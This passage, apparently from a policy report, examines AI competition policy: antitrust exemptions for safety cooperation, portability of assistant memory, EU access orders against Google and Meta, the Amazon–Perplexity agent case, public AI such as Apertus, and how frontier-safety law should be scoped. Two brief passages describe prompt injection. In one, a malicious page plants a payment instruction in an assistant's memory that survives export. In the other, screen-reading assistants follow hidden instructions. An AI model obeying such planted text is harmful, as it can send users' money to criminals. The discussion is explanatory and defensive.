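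The first example is persuasive because the delay would be short and the government would be directly involved. The second is more troubling for competition. An agreement that made cheap Chinese open-weight models worse would reduce both a security risk and a commercial threat. It would also hurt American startups that build on those models.

Felstead does not want a general exemption either. In the June article, Felstead argues for a narrow mechanism with conditions to stop companies from using it as cover for ordinary collusion, and accepts that antitrust authorities should watch the industry's concentration closely.

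### The case against

The antimonopoly lawyer Zephyr Teachout argues in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) that AI companies are trying to free themselves from rules that other businesses must follow by asking for immunity from collusion law, a special regulator and preemption of state laws. She compares the treatment they want to the broad protection from lawsuits that Congress gave internet platforms thirty years ago, which taught the technology industry to expect special treatment.

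Teachout thinks that companies can share safety information without colluding, and that collusion would weaken the deterrent effect of liability. She does not explain the second point in detail, but collusion could weaken deterrence by making negligence harder to prove. A person injured by an AI system can strengthen a negligence case by showing that a more careful company took a precaution the defendant skipped. If all the leading companies have agreed on the same precautions, the injured person may have no such company to point to.

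However, the bill would create a defense only against antitrust claims, so injured people could still sue for negligence. If liability were enough to make developers careful, they would have less need for an agreement. But liability is weakest against catastrophes too large for any company to pay for, which are the ones a slowdown would be meant to prevent.

Hanley and Rao called the request for an exemption a ruse, but their article proposes a structure for safety talks until there is "real leadership" in Washington. Someone can therefore oppose the exemption and still think competitors should sometimes discuss a dangerous flaw.

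### Other ways to cooperate

An exemption is only one of several options, and most of the others would cover information-sharing more easily than a slowdown.

| Route | What it could cover | Protection from private lawsuits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | Information-sharing and joint tests | None | Officials can withdraw it |
| Business review letter | One specific plan | None | Often takes months |
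| Cybersecurity information-sharing law of 2015 | Cyber threats and defenses | Exemption | Covers only part of AI risk |
| Joint-research statute | Joint research and testing | Actual damages, not triple | Excludes limits on output |
| Standards-body statute | Writing technical standards | Same, but only for the standards body | Leaves participating companies exposed |
| Government-supervised agreement | Possibly a slowdown | A defense, if companies follow the rules | Officials may favor the participants |
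| Legal duty to stop | A slowdown | No agreement to attack | Congress has to pass it |

In December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which dated from 2000, without replacing them. Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, voted against the withdrawal, so he may not oppose guidance even though he is suspicious of an exemption. The agencies have since asked for public comment on new guidelines. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked them to include clear safe harbors for work on AI safety and cybersecurity.

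A business review letter is more specific than guidance. A company describes a plan, and the Justice Department states whether it currently intends to challenge it. This process would suit a long-term testing program much better than an urgent warning about a flaw. Neither guidance nor a letter would stop a state or a private plaintiff from suing.

Cybersecurity offers a useful precedent. In April 2014 the agencies declared that antitrust law did not prevent companies from legitimately sharing information about cyber threats. Companies remained nervous, so Congress passed an exemption in December 2015. The exemption probably changed little about what was legal, as Just Security acknowledges, but it made companies more confident. Congress could broaden it to cover stolen models and dangerous capabilities without letting companies agree on a slowdown. But the law needs renewal, and Roll Call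 reports that political objections have held up a long-term extension. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have extended the law through fiscal year 2035.

Felstead's March article suggests amending the joint-research statute to permit limits on output that respond to a specific danger, as long as they are temporary, public and open to review. Those conditions would fix several weaknesses in the Schiff–Banks bill. A more modest option is to have a standards body write the safety tests. The standards statute would not protect companies that misused the body, as companies did in *Hydrolevel* and *Allied Tube*, which is reassuring.

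The Defense Production Act of 1950 offers a precedent for government supervision. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defense. Officials attend the meetings and keep records, and the attorney general must find that no less anticompetitive agreement could achieve the same purpose. Using this process for AI would be much safer than relying on a secret notice that nobody has to approve. But officials who manage an agreement for years can come to see protecting its members as their job, as the Civil Aeronautics Board did with airlines.

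In November 2026, the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust specialists whether an agreed slowdown needed special protection (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Most preferred one of the milder options, with many favoring guidance or business review letters, and almost none wanted Congress to write a special exemption. One recalled the "long history" of industries using safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. The Chamber published the answers without names or a count, so they are a sample of expert opinion, not a proper survey.

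The panelists disagreed about existing law. One thought the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation, while another warned that *Professional Engineers* might bar courts from weighing safety against competition at all. Both could be right about different conduct. Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. That seems true of testing and warnings, but much less plausible for a binding pause, which guidance could not protect from private lawsuits.

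Companies with customers in Europe would also have to comply with EU law, whatever Congress did. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty bans agreements that restrict competition, except some that bring wider benefits. *Artificial Intelligence & Antitrust* (2021) found possible conflicts between that ban and cooperation on safe AI, and suggested ways for companies to reduce them.

Felstead thinks the cleanest way to arrange a slowdown is a law that requires developers to stop when a model crosses a specified danger threshold. A company that obeys such a law isn't conspiring with anyone. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, tentatively proposes domestic rules on when developers may build AI above a given level of capability. The Sanders–Casar bill would also slow development by law.

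Unlike a private agreement, a legal duty also binds developers that refuse to sign, and they may well be the least careful. It would let elected officials, rather than the companies, decide how long a slowdown should last. But it needs an act of Congress, and a threshold set below today's best models could stop smaller developers from catching up.

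## What would interoperability and portability rules change?

These rules would make it easier for users to leave a large AI company, and for its rivals to reach customers through phones, apps and websites that other companies own. Interoperability means that products from different companies can work together. Portability means that users can take their data, settings or history from one service to another. Unlike structural separation, neither requires a company to sell anything.

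### What keeps customers where they are

| What holds the customer | Why leaving is costly | What a rule could do |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation history and memory | A new assistant knows nothing about the user | Require an export that other assistants can read |
| Custom instructions | They may work differently on another model | Little, since the user can already copy the text |
| Fine-tuned models | The customer usually cannot take a closed model away | Guarantee the return of the training examples |
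| Connected tools | The user must set up every connection again | Require a common interface |
| Cloud contracts | Exit fees, spending commitments and engineering work | Ban the fees and set deadlines for switching |
| Default placement | Gemini comes with Android phones and Copilot with Office | Give rival assistants the same access |

### Moving two years of memory

Suppose Maria, a self-employed bookkeeper in Spain, has used one assistant for two years. It holds 3,000 conversations, 200 notes about her and her work, a page of instructions, and connections to her email, calendar and accounting software. A rival's service would be worth €10 a month more to her. If rebuilding everything takes 20 hours and she values her time at €30 an hour, moving costs her €600 in time and takes five years to pay off. If a transfer takes one hour, moving pays off in three months.

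Maria can already do a crude version of this transfer by asking the old assistant to write out what it remembers and pasting the result into the new one, but she can't tell what it left out. A proper transfer needs a common format. Conversations are easy to move because they are plain text, but notes are harder, since "Maria avoids nuts" could record an allergy or a dislike. Each note should carry its date and show whether Maria said it or the assistant inferred it. Many assistants also index text with embeddings, lists of numbers that help them find relevant passages. A different model can't use those numbers, so the new provider has to compute its own.

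The connections should not move. Maria's email provider gave her old assistant a digital key, and passing it on would give another company access without the provider's knowledge. The new assistant should request its own key, and Maria should cancel the old one.

Several parties have to check consent. The old provider must make sure the request comes from Maria and not from a thief or an ex-partner with her phone. The new provider must tell her how it will use the data, including whether it will train models on it. Each connected service has to confirm the access it is granting. Data protection authorities can punish failures afterward. Nobody asks Maria's clients for consent, although many of the conversations are about their tax affairs.

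The exported file would bring together Maria's health worries, her clients' accounts and perhaps a password she once typed into a chat. It could also carry an attack. If a malicious web page had tricked the old assistant into noting that invoice payments should go to a certain bank account, the transfer would copy that note to the new assistant. The new assistant should therefore treat imported notes as information to check rather than follow them as instructions. The old provider also keeps its copy until Maria has it deleted.

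EU law already covers part of this. Article 20 of the GDPR lets people obtain the personal data they have provided to a company in a machine-readable format, and have it sent directly to another company where technically feasible. Under official guidance, this right covers data the company observed, such as a record of use, but not what it inferred. Maria can therefore move her conversations, but perhaps not the assistant's conclusion that she worries about money. A rule for AI memory would need to cover such conclusions to have much effect. A provider could fairly say that its method of reaching them is its own work, but Maria would be taking only the conclusions.

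Portability can also help dominant companies. If every provider has to offer transfers, it becomes as easy for Google to win a startup's customers as the reverse. The EU's Data Act handles a similar problem with data from connected devices, such as cars, by barring the largest platforms from receiving it under the Act's sharing rules. A law on AI memory could instead require only large providers to offer exports.

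### Common interfaces and cloud contracts

Tools are easier to move because the industry has already settled on a common interface, the Model Context Protocol. Anthropic published it in November 2024, OpenAI and Google adopted it in 2025, and Anthropic then handed it to a foundation. A calendar company writes one program that lists what the calendar can do, such as finding a free hour, and what information each task needs. The assistant's software shows this list to the model, the model chooses a task and fills in the details, and the calendar program carries it out. With the common interface, connecting 5 assistants to 100 tools takes 105 pieces of software, one for each assistant and each tool, instead of as many as 500 separate connections.

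No law required this, but the companies had good reason to cooperate because every assistant becomes more useful when more tools work with it. They have much less reason to make memory portable, because that helps customers leave. A legal duty would therefore make more difference for memory than for tools. The protocol doesn't force anyone to cooperate, though, so a calendar company can use it and still refuse to work with a particular assistant.

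Moving a business from one cloud to another is much harder. Since September 2025 the Data Act has let cloud customers in the EU switch with at most two months' notice, normally followed by a transition of no more than 30 days. Providers may still charge customers what the switch costs the provider, but from January 12, 2027 they may not charge for switching at all.

This will probably help less than it sounds. Taking 500 terabytes out of a cloud at 5 cents per gigabyte costs $25,000. But some of the businesses Narechania and Sitaraman describe wouldn't switch providers for a 20% discount. A business like that with a $2 million annual cloud bill would be turning down $400,000 a year, so the exit fee can be only a small part of what keeps it from switching. The Act also doesn't cancel a customer's promise to spend a minimum amount.

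### Access to phones and messaging apps

Letting users export their data cannot remove the advantage of an assistant built into their phone. On Android, Gemini can wake at a spoken phrase, use what is on the screen and operate other apps. Assistants that users install themselves cannot use most of these functions. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which puts special duties on the largest platforms, requires Google to give competitors the same access that its own services have.

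On July 16, 2026, the European Commission applied this to AI by requiring Google to open 11 Android features free of charge, according to its *Alphabet specification proceedings*. Android reaches about 60% of European mobile users. With the user's consent, a rival assistant could listen for its own wake word, run in the background, or order a meal by operating a delivery app. Most of the changes are due by August 1, 2027, but Google has another year to let several assistants listen for their wake words at once.

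Rivals might not use the access. Daring Fireball's *European Commission* (2026) points out that Apple built interfaces for competing browser engines to comply with the same law, and nobody has released such an engine. It predicts that the major assistants will likewise ignore features available only on Android in the EU. That is a fair warning, but ChatGPT and Claude already have Android apps, and adding a feature to an app should take much less work than building a browser engine.

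The Commission used ordinary antitrust law in the WhatsApp dispute. In October 2025, Meta barred rival AI services from the interface that connects businesses' systems to WhatsApp. The developer of the Poke assistant, a French startup called Agentik and a Spanish rival complained, according to The News International's *EU orders Meta to allow free WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026). Meta then offered access for a fee, which the EU's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, called "not economically sustainable for competitors."

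On June 9, 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore rival AI chatbots' access to WhatsApp until June 2029 or the end of its investigation. Meta said it would appeal and complained that OpenAI and other huge companies would get a paid product for free (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Meta has a point about who benefits, but the order brings back the terms that applied before the ban, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, and the Commission rejected Meta's argument that technical pressures justified shutting rivals out.

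### Google's search data

AI assistants need a search engine to answer questions about current events, and Google can improve its own by studying billions of queries and clicks. A second decision of July 16 requires Google to share anonymized search data with competitors. AI chatbots that offer search can receive it too, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) reports that they will get daily records for five years at cost-based prices.

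Google tried and failed to remove more than 90% of unique queries. Sharing these queries with rivals could compromise privacy, since a search for a rare disease in a small town could identify the patient. But withholding them would make the data less useful, because a rival learns little from common queries that it already answers well.

Google appealed both decisions on September 29. It argues that Android is already open and that the data order lacks adequate safeguards and consent, according to Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026). The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026) reports that Google must start sharing data in January 2027 unless the EU court suspends the order, as Google has requested.

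The American search case produced a similar remedy. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta ordered Google to give qualified competitors part of its search index and some data on what users search for and click. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked to delay the sharing, and the Justice Department then appealed too.

The two remedies differ in who checks a competitor's security. In the United States, the government does this with advice from a technical committee, while in Europe, Google may first assess whether sharing with a particular company would create serious risks. The American arrangement leaves less room to use security as a pretext for refusing to share, because the government doesn't compete in search.

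### May a user's agent shop on someone else's site?

Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, in November 2025 over Comet, a browser with an assistant that can shop for its user. In March 2026 a federal judge barred the assistant from Amazon accounts. The judge reasoned that an agent may break anti-hacking law by ignoring a site's ban even if the user gave it permission, as Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains. In a 2016 precedent summarized by Mondaq, an appeals court let Facebook shut out another company even though users had willingly given that company their passwords.

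The same appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, threw out the order against Perplexity on August 4. According to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, the court based its decision on how Comet works. The browser runs on the user's own computer. Its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions back, but those servers never contact Amazon's. The court concluded that the user is the one accessing Amazon, so the anti-hacking claims against Perplexity would probably fail.

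Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless," as Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports. The court left the ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), and the case returns to the trial judge.

This protects agents from one kind of lawsuit but gives them no right of access. Amazon can still restrict agents in its terms of service or try to block them technically. An agent that logs in from its maker's servers might also do worse in court than Comet did.

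### When is security a pretext?

Open access gives attackers more ways to get in. An assistant that reads a screen also reads any instructions that a criminal has hidden on a web page, and it may follow them. This is more dangerous when the assistant can operate a banking app, because the user may lose money instead of just getting a bad answer in a chat.

Google warns that giving outside apps such deep permissions risks a security catastrophe, according to *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features* (Siddiqui, 2026). Amazon complained that Comet did not disclose when an agent was shopping and that it sent sensitive data to Perplexity's servers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026). These dangers are real, but both companies also have their own assistants to protect, and AT&T once gave similar reasons for banning the Carterfone.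 Gemini can fall for hidden instructions too, so the useful comparison is between the rival and the platform's own assistant.

Certification allows that comparison if the tests are public and the platform's own assistant must pass them too. The Android decision partly meets these conditions. Google may restrict five sensitive features, including screen automation and access to data that apps store on the phone, to assistants that meet privacy and security standards. It must publish the final terms by May 1, 2027, and each assessment may take at most four weeks. Independent bodies will certify assistants alongside Google.

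However, Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) notes that Google approves those bodies, can revoke a certificate and appoints whoever hears appeals. One criterion, that an assistant be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks," is too vague to check. The Commission had previously refused to let Apple decide who could access its system. *Keeping the Gate* suggests that officials now see AI agents as more dangerous than the devices in Apple's case. That seems reasonable, but the five features are also roughly the ones a competing assistant needs most.

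*The DMA Compliance Trap* (April 2026), from EPICENTER, a network of free-market think tanks, proposed a better way to divide access. Every app would get ordinary access, while deep access would require certification under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a general product security law. A public standard would protect users without letting Google choose its competitors, but certification would have to be cheap enough for startups.

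Scoped permissions limit an assistant to what a task requires. Maria could let hers read this week's calendar, or spend up to €50 at one supermarket, without giving it control of her phone. A platform that fears fraud should be willing to grant permissions too narrow to allow much damage. If it refuses even those, it is probably protecting its business. But a platform would be right to refuse an assistant that requests access to the whole screen to set an alarm, because the task doesn't require it.

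Logs record what assistants did. If rival assistants caused 3 security incidents per million actions and Gemini caused 4, suspending the rivals would look like a pretext, but if the rivals caused 40, Google would have a good case. A regulator needs the logs for both Gemini and its rivals, but Google should not see its rivals' logs in full, since they would reveal what competitors' customers do. Outside scrutiny matters too, but the final Android decision provides for less of it than the draft did. Wolters Kluwer reports that Google no longer has to publish most of its progress reports unless the Commission asks for them.

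It is reasonable for Amazon to want agents to identify themselves, since disclosure takes little effort and helps a site trace fraud. But a site can easily block an agent that identifies itself, so the agent's maker has little reason to comply unless the site must admit agents that meet the conditions.

### Why training would cost as much as before

None of these rules makes chips, electricity or engineers cheaper. A newcomer that needs $1 billion to train a frontier model will still need it after Google has opened Android. Maria's memories help an assistant serve her, but they don't provide the computing power to train a model. Google's search data would be the most useful for training, but BTW Media notes that recipients may use it only to develop and improve search services, and that Google keeps its algorithms.

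Easier switching could help a newcomer raise money. If investors expected it to win two million subscribers instead of one million, at $200 a year each, its expected revenue would rise by $200 million a year. That would make a $1 billion investment more attractive, but the company would still have to spend the money before it had a model to sell.

The rules would most help companies that have a good assistant but no phone operating system or messaging app of their own. A small company like Agentik, which can build on other companies' models, might not survive without access to WhatsApp. Among developers of frontier models, OpenAI and Anthropic would benefit most, so the rules would weaken Google's and Meta's hold on customers without adding many new developers.

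## Could publicly owned AI reduce dependence on large companies?

Interoperability rules don't lower the cost of training a model, so some antimonopoly writers want governments to build AI themselves. People use "public AI" to mean four things: computing power that a government offers researchers and startups, open models built with public money, an AI service for citizens, and agencies' own staff and systems. A government can provide any of these without the others.

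### The case for each

Public computing is meant for work that companies neglect. Sitaraman and Pascal (2024) observe in *The National Security Case for Public AI* that technology companies have spent billions of dollars choosing which videos and advertisements people see, and far less on improving veterans' benefits. They say companies also neglect AI safety, and they want public employees and independent researchers to have the computing power to build and test frontier models.

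Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, argue that a public AI model would provide a "competitive baseline" that private companies would have to match to win business. Researcher Nathan Sanders and security expert Bruce Schneier were responding to Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal that the government take half the stock of the big AI companies. They objected that a government that gained whenever Nvidia grew would have a reason to promote chip sales and suppress competition. A public model would not give the government a financial stake in Nvidia's growth.

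A public service would let people use a model they cannot run themselves. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) argues that downloadable weights are useless to almost everyone without hosting, tools and an interface. Sanders, Schneier and Eisen (2024), in *How public AI can strengthen democracy*, add that public ownership could guarantee that the technology stays available on fair terms, whereas a company may raise its price or stop supporting an unprofitable language.

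Agencies that could build AI themselves would be better at buying and regulating it. Suppose a contractor charges an agency $5 million a year to sort benefit claims, and the agency's own engineers could do the job just as well for $3 million. Once the contractor knows this, it can't charge much more than $3 million. Sitaraman and Pascal expect this effect even if the government never sells AI to anyone. The same engineers could also tell a regulator whether a company's safety claims make sense.

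### What governments have built so far

CalCompute, California's publicly owned cloud, is still a plan. SB 53 set up a 14-member consortium to design it, but the project takes effect only if the legislature appropriates money, according to the advocacy coalition California Compute. The statute, as reproduced by CounselStack, requires the consortium's report, due on January 1, 2027, to estimate the cost of building and maintaining the system.

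The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in January 2024. With support from 14 federal agencies and 28 private partners, it connected more than 400 research teams to computing, data and models (CPS-VO's *NSF Announces Funding to Establish the National AI Research Resource Operations Center*). In September 2026 the National Science Foundation gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run a permanent operations center (Bruch, 2026). The money pays for coordination, not research or new computers (Grantexec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*). The private partners include Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft (Government Executive, 2026). Sitaraman and Pascal said the pilot was not truly public because it relied on the dominant companies for computing power.

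Switzerland has gone further and trained its own models. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing center released Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They published the weights, training data and code. Training the larger version took about 6 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one processor running for one hour) and 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations, according to the technical report *Apertus* (2025). That is about a fifteenth of the 10²⁶ operations that define a frontier model in California. Version 1.5, released in July 2026, added images and sound.

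The EU is spending the most. It is setting up 19 AI factories, which offer startups and small companies free support alongside public supercomputers, and plans up to seven larger "gigafactories" (EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026). Each gigafactory must have at least three to four times as many advanced processors as the most powerful AI factories. EU and national funding could reach €10 billion, with at least €20 billion expected from private investors, according to ERA Portal Austria (2026). In November the organizers moved one of the two bidding deadlines to February 2027 to give governments time to commit their money (EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026). The gigafactories are supposed to begin operating within 18 months of selection, so they will probably not be ready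 before the second half of 2028.

Most of these projects are small compared with Anthropic's spending on computing, which was nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $4.5 million an hour.

| Project | Public money | Time Anthropic takes to spend as much |
|---|---|---|
| CalCompute | None until the legislature votes it | – |
| NAIRR operations center | $35 million over five years | 8 hours |
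| Swiss AI Initiative, including Apertus | About $55 million | 12 hours |
| EU gigafactories | Up to €10 billion, mostly after 2027 | 3 to 4 months |

The Swiss figure is a rough estimate based on the 10 million GPU-hours that EPFL's *Apertus* page reports, at an assumed $3 each, plus a grant of 20 million Swiss francs mentioned in a personal blog post, Tutorial of Life's *Apertus why fully open matters more* (2026). The NAIRR figure leaves out the computing power that agencies and companies contribute. Anthropic also uses much of its computing to serve customers, so the comparison exaggerates the gap in training. Even so, only the European funding is on the scale of a leading company's budget.

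### Can a weaker public model discipline the market?

Supporters disagree about how good a public model has to be. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Public AI* (2025) says that public policy must keep available at least one fully open model that is nearly as capable as the best private systems. Sanders and Schneier accept that Apertus does not seriously compete with OpenAI and Anthropic on performance, but think it can still put pressure on them. Imanol Schlag, one of the leaders of Apertus, said that it "is not about competing with frontier models" (CSCS, 2026).

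A public model limits what a company can charge in a simple way:

highest private price = cost of using the public model + value of the private model's advantage

Suppose a translation office can use a public model for 10 cents a page, and a private model's better drafts would save the office 20 cents a page in corrections. The private company can then charge at most 30 cents a page. But if a private model can complete a programming job worth $500 and the public model can't, the private company can charge up to about $500, and the public model does not lower that limit.

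Companies already give away better models than Apertus. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) compares the model with Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5, both open-weight models less than half its size. The scores are percentages, with the models' extended reasoning turned off.

| Test | Apertus 1.5 (70B) | Gemma 4 (31B) | Qwen3.5 (27B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 56.4 | 84.8 | 81.9 |
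| Mathematics (MATH) | 52.9 | 78.7 | 74.9 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 70.3 | 92.0 | 96.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 87.8 | 90.9 | 88.0 |
| Knowledge of Switzerland (SwitzerlandQA) | 69.8 | 77.8 | 74.3 |

For most purposes, a customer unhappy with OpenAI's prices would do better to download Gemma or Qwen than the public model, Apertus, so Gemma and Qwen do more to hold prices down. Apertus is better seen as insurance in case Google and Alibaba stop releasing their weights, since a country that had never trained a model would then have to learn how.

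By September 2026, people had downloaded Apertus more than four million times, and its community lead knew of at least 70 outside deployments, according to Ibrahim (2026) in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* The canton of Ticino has chosen it to translate administrative documents. Artificialy, a local AI company, says it often prefers Apertus for translation between Switzerland's national languages. But Liip, a Zurich agency, had not used it for clients because its answers did not stick closely enough to their sources.

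The yardstick is therefore most plausible for translation, summaries and searches through a fixed set of documents, where the result is easy to check and a small gap in quality matters little. It is weak for programming and for agents that carry out long tasks, which Xu and colleagues say they did not design this version for. It is also weak for factual questions without a search tool. On one test of short questions, the larger model gave false answers about 60% of the time.

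Apertus may be more useful as a standard for judging companies' conduct. Its developers trained it on openly available data, excluded sites whose owners had opted out, even from older data collections, and published a list of every dataset. This shows that developers can document training data on this scale, even if a company claims otherwise.

It could still reply that such care makes a model worse. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages, told Ibrahim that full openness rules out some data and so affects performance. This probably explains part of Apertus's weaker result. But two other fully open models, OLMo 3.1 and K2-V2, scored 66.0% and 73.3% on the general knowledge test, so there must be other causes too, such as stricter data rules, less computing power or different training methods.

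### Cost, staff and falling behind

Catching up would be expensive. At $3 per GPU-hour, the main Apertus training run cost about $18 million in computing. A run of 10²⁶ operations at the same efficiency would cost around $270 million, before salaries, failed experiments and the computers needed to serve users. A rich country could afford that once, but would have to pay again for each new generation of models. One of Artificialy's engineers estimated that the first Apertus was about two years behind the best American models when it launched. Apertus also uses a large share of Switzerland's public computing, which other scientists need.

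Sitaraman and Pascal reply that public AI would complement private investment, and that the US government has managed large projects before, including the Apollo program and the early internet. But Lockwood (2024), who works in AI infrastructure, argues in *A critique of the call for public AI* that most of the money would be spent duplicating existing data centers. He adds that the government does not need to own every layer, since the national laboratories have run supercomputers successfully for decades by working with private contractors.

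Lockwood's main objection is that the "more affordable mission-driven staff" Sitaraman and Pascal hope for do not exist among AI experts. The government would have to offer competitive pay, a clear mission and a good place to work, or its best people would leave for industry. Apertus is partial evidence against this objection, since more than 100 people contributed to it, mostly from universities and research institutes. Students may accept lower pay for a rare chance to help build a large model, though many will presumably take the experience to a company afterward.

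Hiring in-house experts is easier than staffing a national AI developer. Fifty engineers at $400,000 each, roughly what Anthropic advertises for entry-level jobs, would cost $20 million a year. They could run existing open-weight models, test contractors' products and advise regulators without training a model from scratch. For most governments, this looks like the cheapest way to become less dependent on large companies.

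### The same suppliers

A government that buys its own computers still depends on the companies that supply the chips. According to SATW's *Compliant by design*, Apertus was possible because Switzerland had more than 4,000 suitable Nvidia processors, which it was lucky to have bought before the United States restricted their export. For the gigafactories, the European Commission has signed letters of intent with three American companies, Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm (CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*).

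Public money can therefore flow back to the dominant companies. If half of the €30 billion for the gigafactories went on Nvidia chips at the company's 75% margin, Nvidia would earn more than €11 billion above its costs, more than the whole public contribution. Companies will also lead the consortia that build and operate the gigafactories, and governments will buy computing time, so the gigafactories are not really publicly owned. Lockwood calculates that the EU and national governments would each cover 17% of the capital cost and the consortium 66%, and thinks the result looks more like a subsidy for private enterprise than a public resource.

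This arrangement could still help a startup that cannot get computing time from Amazon or Google, if the contracts reserve enough time for small users at a published price. Without such terms, a large company could benefit most.

### Control by the government of the day

Public ownership also gives politicians power over AI. Lockwood calls it absurd to say that a public system would be free of conflicts of interest. Sitaraman and Pascal themselves recall that the US government spied on civil rights leaders, and they want strict privacy rules and independent oversight. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *How to build AI for democracy*, concede that public bodies can be corrupted, but note that voters can replace the people who run them, but not the people who run OpenAI.

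Elections are a slow remedy for a researcher who loses access to a public computer after criticizing a minister. An open model offers better protection, because a new government cannot take back copies that people have already downloaded. Apertus's developers also publish the charter of values that guides its training, so outsiders could notice changes to it. A government-hosted chat service has neither safeguard unless the law provides one.

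### Would a public developer join the race?

In most of the AI race models that worry safety advocates, another developer at the frontier would add to the danger, whoever owned it. This is an objection only to a government trying to match OpenAI and Anthropic, not to public computing for safety research or to an agency employing its own engineers.

Sitaraman and Pascal argue that a public developer would be more careful than private companies. It would not need to release a product to earn money, and it could keep a dangerous model in a classified facility. The government has long guarded nuclear weapons and disease samples. A public developer could also accept a legal limit on its training without worrying about its share price.

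These are good reasons to expect a government to release a model more slowly, but they give less reason to expect slower development. States race too. Rivalry with another country drove the Manhattan Project and Apollo, which Sitaraman and Pascal include among their examples of public innovation, and their case for public AI rests heavily on competition with China. A public developer would be safer only if the law that created it required it to stop at agreed limits and the government kept to them when a rival pulled ahead.

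Publishing a model's weights also lets users retrain it to remove its safeguards. Xu and colleagues tested versions of Apertus with the refusals removed, and say the main protection against malicious use is the model's limited ability. A public model good enough to compete with frontier models would lose that protection, and its developers might have to keep the weights private.

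## How could one law serve both safety and competition?

Structural separation, interoperability and public AI would not change the text of safety law. Legislators could also write that law so that it gives large companies less protection from competition. Some ways of doing this barely reduce safety, but others involve a real loss of safety, mostly because a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large one's.

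### Which companies should the law cover?

A gradual threshold removes the reward for staying small. In the earlier example of a cliff, a company that reached $500 million in revenue took on duties costing $10 million a year and had to grow to $550 million to recover its profit. Suppose those duties instead cost 2% of revenue above $500 million, up to the same $10 million. At $550 million, the company would spend $1 million on them and earn $109 million, compared with $100 million just below the threshold. Growth would always increase its profit. An agency could phase in duties this way by auditing a newly covered company every three years and a larger one every year.

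The safety risk is that a growing company would get less scrutiny just when its models might first become dangerous. Legislators could reduce this risk by phasing in the audits and paperwork but requiring tests for dangerous capabilities from the start.

The FRONTIER Act, with its three tiers of duties, comes closest to this design. Representative Scott Franklin, one of its sponsors, said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way." Each tier still brings a small, abrupt increase in duties. Exemptions may also help less than legislators expect. Lawfare notes that startups dispute that revenue thresholds spare them extra compliance work. One possible reason is that large customers demand the same documents from exempt suppliers.

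In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating companies instead of models. Their sample clause covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development last year, or plans to this year. They argue that training compute predicts a model's danger poorly. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini beat many larger models at mathematics and programming, although it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's compute threshold. Compute is also hard to count, because regulators would have to decide whether to include failed training runs or the compute another model used to produce the training data.

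Regulating the company would also cover dangers that have little to do with any one model, such as a stolen algorithm or an employee who sabotages a security system. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this to banking law, which often bases a bank's duties on its size, whereas drug law applies to each product. A developer could report at regular intervals and before major decisions, so nobody would have to define a "new" model. This could help a challenger by avoiding a separate wait for every release, but only if the law didn't also require a license, a question Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open.

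They say a high spending threshold would reduce the pressure toward concentration by exempting smaller companies. It would also cover startups that spend heavily but sell nothing, which the FRONTIER Act leaves in its lowest tier. A developer might try to stay under the threshold by splitting its spending among several companies, but courts already know how to treat related companies as one, and there are so few frontier developers that the split would be obvious.

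A more serious objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies that spend far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they don't have a very good answer. They suggest investing heavily in making critical infrastructure more resilient, which would help no matter who built the model.

They also criticize laws on particular uses of AI, which many progressives favor. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affected access to jobs, loans and other services. An employer that advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the ad. The bill exempted businesses that the federal government classes as small, but it would still have covered far more companies than any frontier law does. A progressive law against present harms could therefore favor large companies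 more than a catastrophic-risk law would, unless legislators set its thresholds with the same care.

### Who should test the models, and who should pay?

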